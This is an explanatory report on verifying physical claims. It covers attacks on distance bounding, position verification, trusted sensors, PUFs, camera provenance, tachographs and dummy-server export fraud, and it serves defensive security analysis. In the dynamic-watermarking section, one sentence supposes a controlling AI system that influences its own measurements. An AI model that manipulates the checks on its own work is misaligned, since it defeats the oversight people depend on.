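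The high-rate mode's security was still an open problem two years later, according to *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* (2023). *Time for Change* (2023) examined a different weakness, the small difference in speed between two devices' clocks. If the clocks differ by 40 parts per million, they drift apart by 40 nanoseconds every millisecond, and light travels 12 metres in 40 nanoseconds. For one configuration of a planned successor standard, the paper estimated that an attacker could always make the distance appear about 94 metres shorter, which is enough to defeat any lock that depends on the key being nearby.

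These attacks made the receiver misjudge when the signal arrived, without sending any signal faster than light. The standard leaves much of the measurement to the manufacturer, so a buyer should ask for attack tests on the actual chip.

### Why several verifiers can still be fooled

Timing from one verifier shows that a device is within a certain radius. *Quantum position verification* points out that this is awkward if the permitted area is a different shape, such as a rectangular room. The usual solution is to place verifiers around the area and combine their measurements. But *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) proved that, without further assumptions, no protocol of this kind can verify a position if several dishonest devices cooperate.

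Suppose two verifiers are 10 km apart and a device claims to be halfway between them. The verifiers each send a challenge at the same moment, and the device needs both to calculate its reply. The challenges meet at the midpoint in the time light takes to travel 5 km. The reply takes equally long to travel back, so each verifier waits the time light takes to travel 10 km.

Now suppose nobody is at the midpoint, but an accomplice stands 1 km to each side of it. Each accomplice receives the nearer verifier's challenge after 4 km, keeps it and sends a copy to the other accomplice, 2 km away. After 6 km, both have both challenges. Each calculates the correct reply and sends it to the nearer verifier, 4 km away, where it arrives after 10 km in total. The verifiers receive the same replies at the same times as they would from an honest device.

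In the general proof, the attackers place an accomplice on the line between the claimed position and each verifier. Each accomplice starts calculating later than an honest device would, but is closer to its verifier by exactly enough to make up for the delay. Adding verifiers doesn't help, because the attackers can add accomplices. Harder mathematical puzzles don't help either, because the accomplices can calculate anything the honest device can. As *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (2026) explains, the attack works because the accomplices can copy and relay the verifiers' messages.

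### Assumptions that make position checks possible

The theorem applies to devices that have no credential other than their position. A single dishonest device can't exploit it, because timing is enough to locate a lone attacker, as Girish, Gluch and colleagues (2026) note in *Private proofs of when and where*.

Chandran and colleagues point out that a secret key in hardware that nobody can copy also avoids the problem. The accomplices in the example could copy the challenges but couldn't calculate the replies without the chip, which can't be on both sides of the midpoint. This is the most practical assumption for a vaccine logger, but it fails if someone extracts the key, because every accomplice can then have a copy.

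Chandran and colleagues themselves propose assuming that the attackers have limited memory. The verifiers broadcast more random data than the attackers can store. A device at the right place receives the data and a short key at the same moment, so it can calculate the answer immediately. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) calls this setting relatively hard to justify in practice. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues) adds that the security proofs need another strong restriction on the attackers. According to *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification* (2022), all known non-quantum protocols that resist several attackers rely on some assumption about the attackers' hardware.

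Quantum physics offers another defence because, in general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In a simple scheme, one verifier sends a photon and the other sends the direction in which to measure its polarisation. An accomplice who intercepts the photon doesn't yet know the direction, and can keep the photon or pass it on, but not both. Measuring it in the wrong direction gives an unreliable answer.

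Buhrman and colleagues proved that accomplices can still defeat any such scheme if they share enough entangled particles, whose measurements are correlated in ways that ordinary objects can't reproduce. Without shared entanglement, their chance of passing one round of the simple scheme is at most about 0.89, so their chance of passing 100 rounds in a row is less than one in 100,000. Real equipment loses photons and makes errors, so experiments have to tolerate some failures and use far more rounds.

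### Quantum experiments in 2026

In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed two verifiers 195 metres apart to verify a device's position. Their protocol doesn't require trust in the quantum equipment, because it checks for correlations that only entangled particles can produce. They set the threshold so that attackers of the kind they considered would pass with a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁴. The honest device passed 224 of 232 two-minute runs in an analysis that assumed attackers shared no entanglement, and 102 of 103 four-minute runs in one that assumed they shared a very small amount. The protocol located the device within a volume 4.53 times smaller than a non-quantum protocol with the same delays could guarantee.

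Attackers with two pairs of particles as entangled as those in the experiment could defeat the version tested. Each verifier sent only a one-bit challenge. Kavuri and colleagues show that attackers would need more entanglement if the challenges were longer.

Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*, used 20 bits from each verifier and a greater distance between the verifiers, 2 km, and located the device to within 75 metres. The extra delay was about 250 nanoseconds, which adds about 37.5 metres to the distance limit from each verifier, or 75 metres in total. Looking up which measurement to make took about 117 nanoseconds of that delay. The experiment used weak laser pulses, which are easier to produce than single photons, but it needed hollow fibres, in which light travels at nearly its speed in a vacuum.

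In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, Kon, Bigagli and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol to avoid special equipment. The device being located produces pairs of entangled photons and sends one photon from each pair to a verifier, so photons lost on the way don't weaken the security. Using commercially available parts, the researchers verified a device about 60 metres away with just under 22 minutes of data.

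The device narrowly met the thresholds, detecting 19.96% of its photons (the minimum was 19.86%) with an error rate of 1.23% (the maximum was 1.31%). Kon and colleagues allowed an attacker a 1% chance of passing, far more than Kavuri and colleagues did. They also analysed the experiment only against attackers who use the same strategy independently in every round and have limited access to the function that selects the measurements.

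Even a perfect position check would not show which device was there. Girish and colleagues note that the usual definition of security guarantees only that at least one device was at the claimed position. To show that a particular logger was there, the reply would also have to depend on that logger's key.

### Changes between two checks

Small internet of things (IoT) devices, such as networked sensors and locks, may have no TPM. A verifier can instead have such a device run a calculation over its own memory and time the answer. Fink and colleagues mention SWATT, which checks embedded software this way. Parno describes Pioneer, a related system for PCs that relies on malware needing extra time to do the calculation while hiding itself. Pioneer also requires cutting the network connection so that the malware can't pass the calculation to a faster computer.

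These checks describe the device only at the moment it answers. Malware could arrive afterwards and delete itself before the next check. If checks come at random times, with an average of λ per hour, a change that lasts s hours escapes all of them with probability

P = e^(−λs)

With randomly timed checks averaging one an hour, a ten-minute change goes undetected about 85% of the time. Catching 95% of such changes would take a check about every three minutes on average, which could quickly drain a sensor's battery. Checks at fixed times are worse, since an attacker who knows the timetable can avoid them all.

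A lasting record can reveal changes that happened between checks. On the servers that Ozga and colleagues protect, the operating system logs a hash of each file before loading it and adds the entry to a running hash in the TPM. If malware later deletes its entry, the log no longer matches the running hash. The protected program also compares the TPM's restart count with the count it stored at start-up to detect a restart. A small sensor could do the same only if it had a protected register and counter. The log covers only what the system loads, so it can miss an attack that alters a program already running in memory.

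If someone swaps the whole device, the replacement will fail the next challenge unless it has a copy of the enrolled key or can relay the challenge to the original. Extracting a key usually means taking the device offline for a while. The operator can therefore require each device to send a heartbeat (a short signed message) at a set interval, such as every minute, and distrust any device that goes silent for too long. Liu and colleagues proposed a similar rule for vaccine loggers.

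A device can go silent without being attacked. If 1,000 sensors each send a heartbeat every minute and 0.1% of the messages are lost, the operator will miss about 1,440 heartbeats a day. Waiting for three missed heartbeats in a row would remove nearly all of these false alarms if losses were independent, but it would also give an attacker more time, and a radio fault could still silence every sensor in a building at once.

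None of these methods would detect tag transfer. If someone moves a working logger from a vaccine box to a refrigerator, the logger keeps its key and software and continues to send heartbeats. A short-range reader fixed to the box could detect the move by distance bounding, but then someone has to make sure the reader stays attached to the box.

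## Checking that a sensor measures what it is said to measure

A temperature logger can hold the enrolled key, respond from less than a metre away and still measure the temperature of an ice pack instead of the object it is meant to monitor. A thermometer converts heat into a voltage and a circuit converts the voltage into a number before a chip can sign the reading. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on sensors, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) write that the first conversion "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A verifier therefore needs evidence other than the signature to establish what the sensor was exposed to.

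### Sensors that sign their readings

In *I Am a Sensor and I Approve This Message* (2010), Microsoft researchers Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman started from an easier problem, that phone users can fabricate readings with little effort. They pointed out that this discourages people from building services whose users have a reason to lie. A year earlier, in *Towards Trustworthy Participatory Sensing*, Dua, Bulusu and colleagues had proposed a TPM-based defence for projects that collect readings from volunteers' devices.

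Saroiu and Wolman's patent, *Trusted sensors* (2014), describes their two designs in detail. In the first, a small isolated program reads the sensor and the clock, and the TPM signs both readings. The phone's ordinary software receives the signed data but can't change it without being detected. This design needs no hardware beyond the TPM, but the verifier has to trust the isolated program. In the second, each sensor signs its raw reading with its own key, so the signature doesn't depend on the phone's software.

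Giving every sensor a secure clock would be hard, so the second design uses a counter in the TPM that only goes up. Suppose the GPS receiver signs the time 12:00:00 with counter value 41, the thermometer signs 4.1 °C with 42, and the GPS receiver signs 12:00:40 with 43. The thermometer reading must come from those 40 seconds. To show that the sensors belong to one device, the TPM and every sensor sign the same fresh number at registration. Saroiu and Wolman note that this works only if nobody has compromised the device by then.

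A signature like this shows whether someone edited the reading after the sensor produced it, but it can be too strict. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues point out in *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (2012) that cropping a photo before uploading it invalidates the signature, even if the user did not mean to deceive anyone.

They also found that signing the reading alone can be insecure. Some GPS receivers have a mode that outputs simulated positions, and a signature on such a position would be valid. They propose signing the sensor's settings along with its reading, so that the verifier can see which mode it was in.

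However, a sensor's settings don't show whether its surroundings have changed. Liu, Saroiu and colleagues give the example of someone holding a lighter next to a temperature sensor, and they leave such manipulation out of scope.

### Fingerprints that change with the temperature

An ordinary PUF is designed to give the same response in summer and winter, and *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) lists temperature among the influences that a reliable PUF has to withstand. *Sensor Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rosenfeld, Gavas and Karri, 2010) instead describes a sensor PUF, whose response depends on both the challenge and the quantity being measured. Measurement and identification happen in a single physical step, so no unsigned reading passes from a thermometer to a signing chip, where someone could replace it.

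Ordinary memory chips can work this way. Their cells store bits as electric charge, which leaks faster when the chip is warm. Chen, Li and Cao (2019), in *Intrinsic Physical Unclonable Function (PUF) Sensors in Commodity Devices*, let the memory of three Raspberry Pi computers decay for a few seconds in a temperature-controlled chamber and counted the bits that flipped. On one computer the count rose from about 200 at the lowest of five temperatures to about 26,000 at the highest. On another it rose from just over 100 to about 21,600, so each device needs its own calibration.

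Chen and colleagues tested only whether the idea was feasible. Their firmware couldn't start a full operating system, so they didn't know how normal software would affect the counts. The method also can't take fast measurements because it requires seconds of waiting. They mention a more modest use, where a system compares a PUF-based sensor with a conventional one and investigates when the two disagree.

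### Virtual proofs of temperature, distance and destruction

Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, in *Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (2015), developed the idea into a way to prove physical statements over a digital connection. The person making the claim, the prover, needs no stored key or tamper-resistant hardware. Instead, the verifier makes an object, measures it privately and hands it over. For temperature, the steps are:

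1. The verifier puts a PUF chip at each temperature of interest, sends it many random challenges and stores the responses in a secret list.
2. The prover receives the chip and later claims that it is at temperature T.
3. The verifier picks challenges from the list for T, and the prover returns the chip's responses.
4. The verifier accepts if enough responses match, then deletes those entries so that nobody can replay them.

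Rührmair and colleagues built the PUF on a programmable chip and tested it with a million challenges at 13 temperatures from 27 °C to 75 °C. Each response was the majority vote of eleven measurements. At least 3.1% of the responses differed between any two temperatures, while at most 1.4% were unstable over seven repetitions at a fixed temperature.

The gap between 1.4% and 3.1% is enough to tell temperatures apart, but only with many challenges. With 100 challenges, the verifier would expect up to 1.4 mismatches at the right temperature and at least 3.1 at a wrong one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 5,000, it would expect up to 70 and at least 155. If the errors are independent, a limit of 105 mismatches would keep both false rejections and false acceptances below about one in 10,000. One such check a day for a year, at any of the 13 temperatures, would require a list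 of almost 24 million entries.

The test used a single chip and varied only its temperature, whereas a chip in service also ages and runs on an unsteady battery. The steps of 4 °C would be coarse for vaccines, many of which must stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. Security also depends on nobody learning to predict the PUF's responses, and Fei and colleagues describe a history of broken designs that is a reason for caution.

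Even a perfect version would prove only the temperature of the chip. Rührmair and colleagues say that conclusions about the surroundings depend on the application, and that placing the chip in the prover's premises requires assuming that the premises are closed. A supplier could keep the chip in a small refrigerator and the vaccine in a warm van, and the chip's responses would all still be correct.

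For distance, the witness objects were silicone blocks that work like the MIT group's glass-bead tokens. The laser shines through two blocks in a row, so the pattern also depends on the gap between them. In tests with five pairs of blocks, ten laser positions and three gaps, changing the gap altered 36.3% of the bits in the processed image on average, while taking the blocks out and putting them back altered 8.7%.

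The precision is lower than the paper's conclusion suggests. The conclusion gives a resolution of 0.13 micrometres, but the measurements reported in the paper are 130 micrometres for a change in height and 5.45 mm for a shift along the laser beam. The gap between the blocks lies along the beam, so 5.45 mm is the relevant figure. That may still be precise enough to show that two objects are next to each other.

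The proof of destruction uses one optical PUF inside another. Rührmair and colleagues cast a gelatine capsule containing glass beads around a silicone block and recorded the optical patterns before and after casting. The prover first shows possession of the whole object, then dissolves the capsule in water and answers challenges that require the bare block. Across five objects, the recovered blocks differed from the originals on an average of 10.9% of bits, while the encapsulated blocks differed from the originals on 35.7%. Different encapsulated objects differed from one another on only 25.3% of bits, so the margin for telling one capsule from another is narrower.

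They also describe a version with polarised photons, which they didn't build. The verifier sends photons whose polarisation the prover doesn't know, and later announces the directions in which to measure them. A prover who measured each photon before the announcement, in one of the two possible directions at random, would pass with probability 7/8 per photon, and less than one in 600,000 for 100 photons. But an honest prover would have to store the photons until the announcement, which is difficult.

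These proofs of destruction apply to objects made for the purpose. Rührmair and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove the destruction of an arbitrary object, since a pile of ashes doesn't show what burned. Gao, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2015), in *Secure Goods Supply Chain and Key Exchange with Virtual Proof of Reality*, propose using all three proofs to protect goods in transit. The goods would still have to be reliably joined to the witness object.

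### Sensors that question their surroundings

Active sensors send out a signal and measure what comes back. Radar works this way, and so does the drop counter on a hospital drip, which shines light across the falling drops. An attacker can deceive an active sensor by transmitting a false echo.

PyCRA, introduced in 2015, uses the sensor's own signal as a challenge. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments, and if its receiver still picks up a signal, somebody else must be sending it. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) explains that this check is needed because conventional security concentrates on encrypting and processing the data, and often leaves the sensor itself open to physical attack.

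PyCRA assumes that an attacker can't stop quickly enough when the sensor stops transmitting. *Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that this assumption can fail. A digital receiver samples the incoming signal only at intervals, so it misses a false echo that ends before the next sample. Sampling more often gives attackers less time to stop, but they can use faster electronics too. Shin and colleagues built PyCRA into a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. They concluded that no defence against this kind of deception worked robustly across different active sensors.

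PyCRA may still catch slow or careless attackers, but a designer shouldn't rely on it to catch a prepared one. The sensor also measures nothing during the random silences. PyCRA can't check sensors that don't transmit, such as thermometers, because they have no signal to switch off.

A controlled system offers another way to ask a physical question. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes how actuators, the parts that act on the physical world, can add small secret variations to their work. Honest sensors should report the effects. In a cold store, for example, the controller could make slight random changes to the cooling power and check whether the temperature follows them. A simplified model is

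xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b(uₜ + eₜ) + wₜ

where x is the temperature, u the normal cooling command, e the secret change and w random disturbance. The constants a and b describe how the room responds. After each step, the controller subtracts everything it can predict from the reported temperatures z:

rₜ = zₜ₊₁ − a zₜ − b(uₜ + eₜ)

If the sensor is accurate and its readings are genuine, only the disturbance w remains in r. If someone instead replays yesterday's readings, recorded under the same normal commands but different secret changes, r includes the effects of yesterday's changes, and the effects of today's are missing from the readings. If the secret changes affect the temperature as strongly as the disturbance does, the variance of r triples, which the controller can detect after enough steps.

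This test also catches some accurate readings taken in the wrong place. A thermometer that someone has moved to another refrigerator won't follow the secret changes in this one, so the test helps to bind the sensor to the place it is supposed to measure. But the test only works where there is something to control, and an insulated vaccine box has no cooling power to vary. The verifier also has to trust the controller, which is harder if the controller is an AI system that can influence its own measurements.

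### What a signed photograph asserts

Cameras are the most widely sold trusted sensors. Many follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, camera and media companies. The camera signs a set of assertions, such as the time, the camera model and a hash of the image. The assertions and signature together form a manifest, which is normally stored in the image file.

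A valid camera manifest shows that a device with a certified key signed its assertions and that nobody has changed the image since. C2PA doesn't claim that the picture is a true account of an event. If an editor crops the photo, their software can add a second manifest that refers to the first and records the change. The viewer then has to trust that software as well as the camera. A missing manifest proves little, since most cameras don't create one and many websites remove them.

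*PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) partly avoids this reliance on editing software. Its prototype attaches a mathematical proof that the published image was made from a signed original using only permitted changes. The proof for a cropped photo reveals nothing about the part that was removed.

The key can also be tied more closely to the part that captures the light. In *CMOS Image Sensor based Physical Unclonable Function for Coherent Sensor-level Authentication*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derive an identity from tiny manufacturing flaws in the image sensor. This helps show which sensor took a picture, but not whether it photographed a street or a screen showing a street.

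Photographing a screen can produce a misleading picture with a valid signature, just as holding a lighter to a thermometer produces a misleading temperature reading. The light really enters the lens, and the camera works normally. Signed settings might give a clue, such as a focus distance of half a metre for a picture of a mountain.

Measuring depth gives a stronger clue. Sony, for instance, offers news organisations a check that uses depth information recorded by the camera to distinguish a real scene from a flat picture. One way to measure depth is to compare views from two slightly separated points, such as opposite sides of the lens. The smallest difference in depth that the camera can detect is about

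Δz = z²δ / (f b)

where z is the distance to the scene, δ the smallest shift the image sensor can detect, f the focal length and b the separation of the two points. With δ = 0.4 micrometres, f = 50 mm and b = 10 mm, Δz is 0.8 mm at a distance of 1 metre, 8 cm at 10 metres and 8 metres at 100 metres.

A camera that measures depth could easily tell a face from a photograph of a face on a nearby monitor. A distant skyline has no measurable relief, but the camera can tell that it is much farther away than a desktop screen would be. The check is weaker for a very large screen some distance away, and it can't detect a staged scene that has real depth. It would also flag genuine photographs of flat subjects such as paintings, posters and documents, so someone has to judge whether flatness is suspicious for that subject.

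A camera can sign an image it did not fully capture, even without any deception in front of the lens. In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera. Within weeks, a photographer showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could combine a new exposure with an image already on the memory card, even one from a source without C2PA credentials. The camera signed the result as its own, so nobody had to extract its signing key.

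In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service and then revoked all the certificates it had issued for the feature. Revocation is permanent, so verifiers can no longer rely on signatures made with those certificates, and each camera needs a new certificate as well as a fix for the fault. Honest photographers lost their credentials too, because a verifier couldn't tell their pictures from false ones by the signatures.

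Like the GPS receiver in simulated mode, the camera signed data that hadn't come from its sensor at that moment, and the verifier couldn't tell. A buyer of signing cameras should therefore ask the maker which functions can feed stored images into the signing process, and have someone test each one.

### Tachographs in lorries

People have long tried to falsify the records of the tachograph, which logs when and how fast a lorry moves. EU rules generally limit drivers to nine hours at the wheel a day, so drivers and their employers can profit from a false record. A sensor at the gearbox sends pulses to the recorder as the vehicle moves.

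In *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998), the security engineer Ross Anderson drew on a survey of 1,060 British convictions from when tachographs used paper charts. About 70% of the offences involved no tampering. For example, two drivers could meet halfway, swap lorries and start new charts, so that each chart was genuine but together they misrepresented who had driven where. About another 20% involved interfering with what reached the recorder, such as its power supply or the pulses from the gearbox. Tampering with the recorder itself was much rarer.

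These figures cover only convictions, so they may leave out the cleverest frauds. They still suggest that better protection for the stored record would have prevented only a small part of the known fraud, because most offenders moved genuine records or altered the sensor's input.

Digital tachographs became compulsory in new lorries in 2006. Each driver has a personal smart card, and the recorder and gearbox sensor authenticate each other. However, the card's owner may not be the person driving, because a driver can borrow a colleague's card.

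Implementing Regulation 2016/799, which has applied to newly registered lorries since June 2019, adds a physical cross-check. The tachograph also receives satellite positions, and at least every ten seconds it compares the speed from the gearbox sensor with the speed from the satellite signals. It takes the differences from the last five minutes of driving, discards the largest fifth and averages the rest. If the average stays above 10 km/h for five minutes, it records a "vehicle motion conflict".

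The tolerance allows for tunnels and brief errors but should still expose the fraud that matters most. If a lorry travels at 80 km/h while its gearbox sensor indicates that it is parked, the difference is eight times the limit. A cheat would also have to falsify the satellite signals consistently to hide the difference. The second version of this tachograph, required in new vehicles since August 2023, makes that harder by checking authentication data in signals from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system.

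As well as electronic protections, the tachograph rules require approved workshops to seal the gearbox sensor's connection and inspect the installation at least every two years. Roadside officers can read selected data, including recorded motion conflicts, by radio from a moving lorry and use it to decide which vehicles to stop. Since July 2026, vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders for payment have also needed a tachograph.

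The satellite check confirms the lorry's movement but doesn't show who is driving. The record of driving hours depends on drivers using their own cards, so officers still have to compare the card with the driver's face.

### The air monitors in Xi'an

In Xi'an, China, local environmental officials altered the air that a pollution monitor sampled. China's Supreme People's Court published the case in 2018 as Guiding Case No. 104, a model for lower courts.

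An air-monitoring station on a roof in Chang'an District sent hourly data to the national monitoring centre. When the station moved in February 2016, the head of the district's monitoring work kept a key and noted the password of the surveillance computer. Over the next month, he and others repeatedly entered the station and blocked the samplers with cotton yarn, which filtered the air before the instruments measured it. Two of them later deleted surveillance video.

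The instruments apparently worked as designed, but the air they measured had passed through cotton. If they had signed their data, every signature would have been valid. The national centre noticed during a routine review in early March that the station's values were unusually low, and an inspection found the interference.

The court convicted five people of damaging a computer information system and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. It held that the samplers were part of the system because blocking them distorted the data it collected and processed. This addressed the possible defence that nobody had touched the computer.

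The officials had access and a motive, since their superiors were under pressure to improve the district's air quality. Later in 2016, the environment ministry transferred the operation of more than 1,400 monitoring stations from local control to contractors that answered to the national centre. This separates the people who benefit from a low reading from those who have access to the stations.

### Choosing a defence

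A second sensor is often the simplest protection, but only if someone else controls it. Suppose each of three sensors has an independent 5% chance of giving a false reading, and the verifier accepts the majority. The chance that at least two are false is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

If one dishonest person looks after all three loggers, the figure remains 5%. Three loggers packed by the same supplier therefore protect well against a broken sensor but offer almost no protection against a dishonest supplier. A buyer could instead let the carrier or the clinic add its own logger, placed where the supplier can't control its surroundings.

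The sensors' readings must also differ by more than their normal errors before anyone can draw a conclusion. Two thermometers that are each accurate to within 0.5 °C can differ by 1 °C when both are working correctly. If one measures air and the other a bottle of glycol, opening the refrigerator door can temporarily increase the difference. The operator should record the differences during normal use before setting an alarm limit.

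A physical cross-check compares different quantities that have to be consistent. The tachograph compares gearbox pulses with satellite positions. For a refrigerated container, the verifier could compare the reported temperature with the electricity used, the weather along the route and the times when the door was open. A container whose reported temperature stays at exactly 4 °C through a hot afternoon without using any power should be inspected. Such checks are most useful when falsifying the second quantity takes a different kind of access. An inspector's own radio or video inspection can provide one of the quantities.

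The third choice is to control the sensor's surroundings. For the vaccine box, this could mean fixing the probe among the vials, having someone photograph it there before closing the lid, and putting a seal across the lid. At a monitoring station, it means controlling who has keys to the station, placing the inlet where inspectors can see it, and installing cameras whose recordings the staff can't delete. This is less elegant than a temperature-sensitive PUF, but it addresses tampering such as putting cotton in the inlet or an ice pack beside the probe.

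Which safeguard to buy first depends on who would gain from a false reading. A signing sensor may be enough against a hacker who can reach only the phone or the network. If the person who packs the box would gain, the money is better spent on a second logger that this person never handles.

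## Inspecting the objects themselves

Someone who doubts a record can inspect the goods. Inspection can expose fraud even when every number and signature is in order, but only if the inspector does a test that a substitute would fail. US prosecutors say that in one recent case, smugglers staged thousands of non-working replicas of AI servers for inspectors to find.

### The dummy servers

Exporting advanced AI chips to China requires a US licence. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to evade that rule. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets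 out these allegations:

- In 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for its own use.
- A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The prosecutors' specific figure for diverted servers is at least $510 million, and covers only the weeks from late April to mid-May 2025.
- In August 2025, Super Micro audited Company-1. The defendants had staged thousands of replicas at the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real servers.
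- Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same replicas. They used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers, then put the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them.

According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the indictment also accuses Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, to suggest that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* reports the allegation that Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers to an auditor who was being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense.

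On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March charges had included only the first three. The plea was part of a deal, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

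A guilty plea doesn't establish every detail of an indictment, so the number of replicas, for example, is still an allegation. The plea also doesn't prove anything against the other two defendants. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, as Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

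### A test that a replica would fail

Putting a genuine sticker on a replica is a form of tag transfer. The serial number would still match the manufacturer's records, as with Gilead's refilled bottles.

Switching the machine on would have exposed these replicas, since they didn't work. But a smuggler who expects that test could put a cheap working computer in the same case. A stronger test uses the secret key in each advanced AI chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests screening by serial number first, then having a powered-on chip attest to its identity.

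| Test | Replica with a genuine sticker | Cheap computer with a genuine sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Read the serial number | Passes | Passes |
| Switch it on | Fails | Passes |
| Have the chips attest, and compare their keys with the factory record for that serial number | Fails | Fails |

The comparison with the factory record matters because a genuine chip from an older server could also give a valid attestation. The inspector should disconnect the computer in the warehouse from every network and send the challenge from their own equipment. Otherwise the computer could relay the challenge to the real server in China.

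Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to look for signs that someone has moved a sticker and to check the credentials of the people who show them round. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

### How many items to test

Nobody is going to unpack and start thousands of servers in a warehouse, so the inspector has to take a sample. Suppose a fraction f of a large stock consists of replicas, and the test recognises a replica with probability q. If the inspector draws n items at random, the chance of finding at least one replica is

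P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

With 10% replicas and 30 items drawn, the result depends heavily on the test:

| How often the test recognises a replica | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| Always | 96% |
| One time in ten | 26% |
| Never | 0% |

With the weaker test, the inspector would need to examine 299 items to have a 95% chance of detecting a replica. If the test never recognises a replica, enlarging the sample does not help. In the staging that prosecutors describe, the real servers had already left for China. Switching on a single machine might well have exposed this, whereas reading every sticker in the building might not have.

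The 26% figure also holds only if each replica gives the inspector an independent chance to notice something. If one workshop made them all, an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. In the extreme case, the inspector has a 10% chance of recognising all the replicas and a 90% chance of recognising none, so the overall chance of detection is just under 10%.

A cheat can lower the odds of being caught by replacing fewer items. If 1% of the items are replicas, even a perfect test on 30 items finds a replica only about a quarter of the time.

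The inspector also has to choose the sample, because the photos that Sun allegedly provided could show whatever the smugglers wanted. The inspector should draw the sample from the manufacturer's sales records rather than from the boxes on display, because a missing server won't be among those boxes.

Some genuine servers won't start either. If 1% are faulty, a sample of 30 has about a one in four chance of containing at least one faulty server, so when a server fails to start, the inspector should look inside the case before accusing anyone.

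### Stones instead of nickel

Metal can't produce an attestation, and the London Metal Exchange trades nickel through warrants, documents that give the holder ownership of a particular lot in an approved warehouse. In March 2023, the exchange announced that nine nickel warrants were not backed by nickel. The bags were in a Rotterdam warehouse and, according to news reports, contained stones. At six tonnes per warrant, 54 tonnes of nickel were missing, worth about $1.3 million at the time.

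A buyer of such a warrant would have found nothing wrong with the document. The exchange told its warehouses to check their bagged nickel, including by weighing it. Weighing is a good test for this fraud because nickel is about three times as dense as ordinary rock, so a bag of stones of the same size should weigh roughly a third as much. A much larger bag of stones could match the weight, so the warehouse should check the size too.

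The nine warrants covered about 0.14% of the exchange's nickel stock. A random sample of 30 lots would have had a 4% chance of including at least one of the false lots. Raising that chance to 95% would have required sampling about 1,800 lots, more than a quarter of the stock. But the false lots were all in one warehouse, so sampling each warehouse separately would have been far more efficient. When a test is as easy as weighing, it may be simpler to check every lot.

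According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), nuclear inspectors rely heavily on looking, counting, measuring items with a tape and tipping cans of nuclear material to feel their weight. They also use weight sensors, radiation detectors and, rarely, X-ray scanners to find dummy items or small thefts from many cans. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) send samples to laboratories as well.

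### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare ways to check that exported AI chips are still where they should be. They consider only methods that the US government, exporters or accredited auditors could introduce within about a year.

| Format | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Main costs | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site visit | High | Invasive | Inspectors' time and travel | Staged equipment, false credentials |
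| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Secure cameras and their installation | Staging, AI-generated video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staff time on both sides | Staging, AI-generated video |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | A chip register, secure storage and trained staff | Swapped serial numbers, replicas |

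The ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates. Visits are one of the two formats with a high rating, but prosecutors say the smugglers staged replicas for a visit. A visit therefore probably deserves that rating only if the inspector also tests the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve visits for high-risk exports because visits take so much labour.

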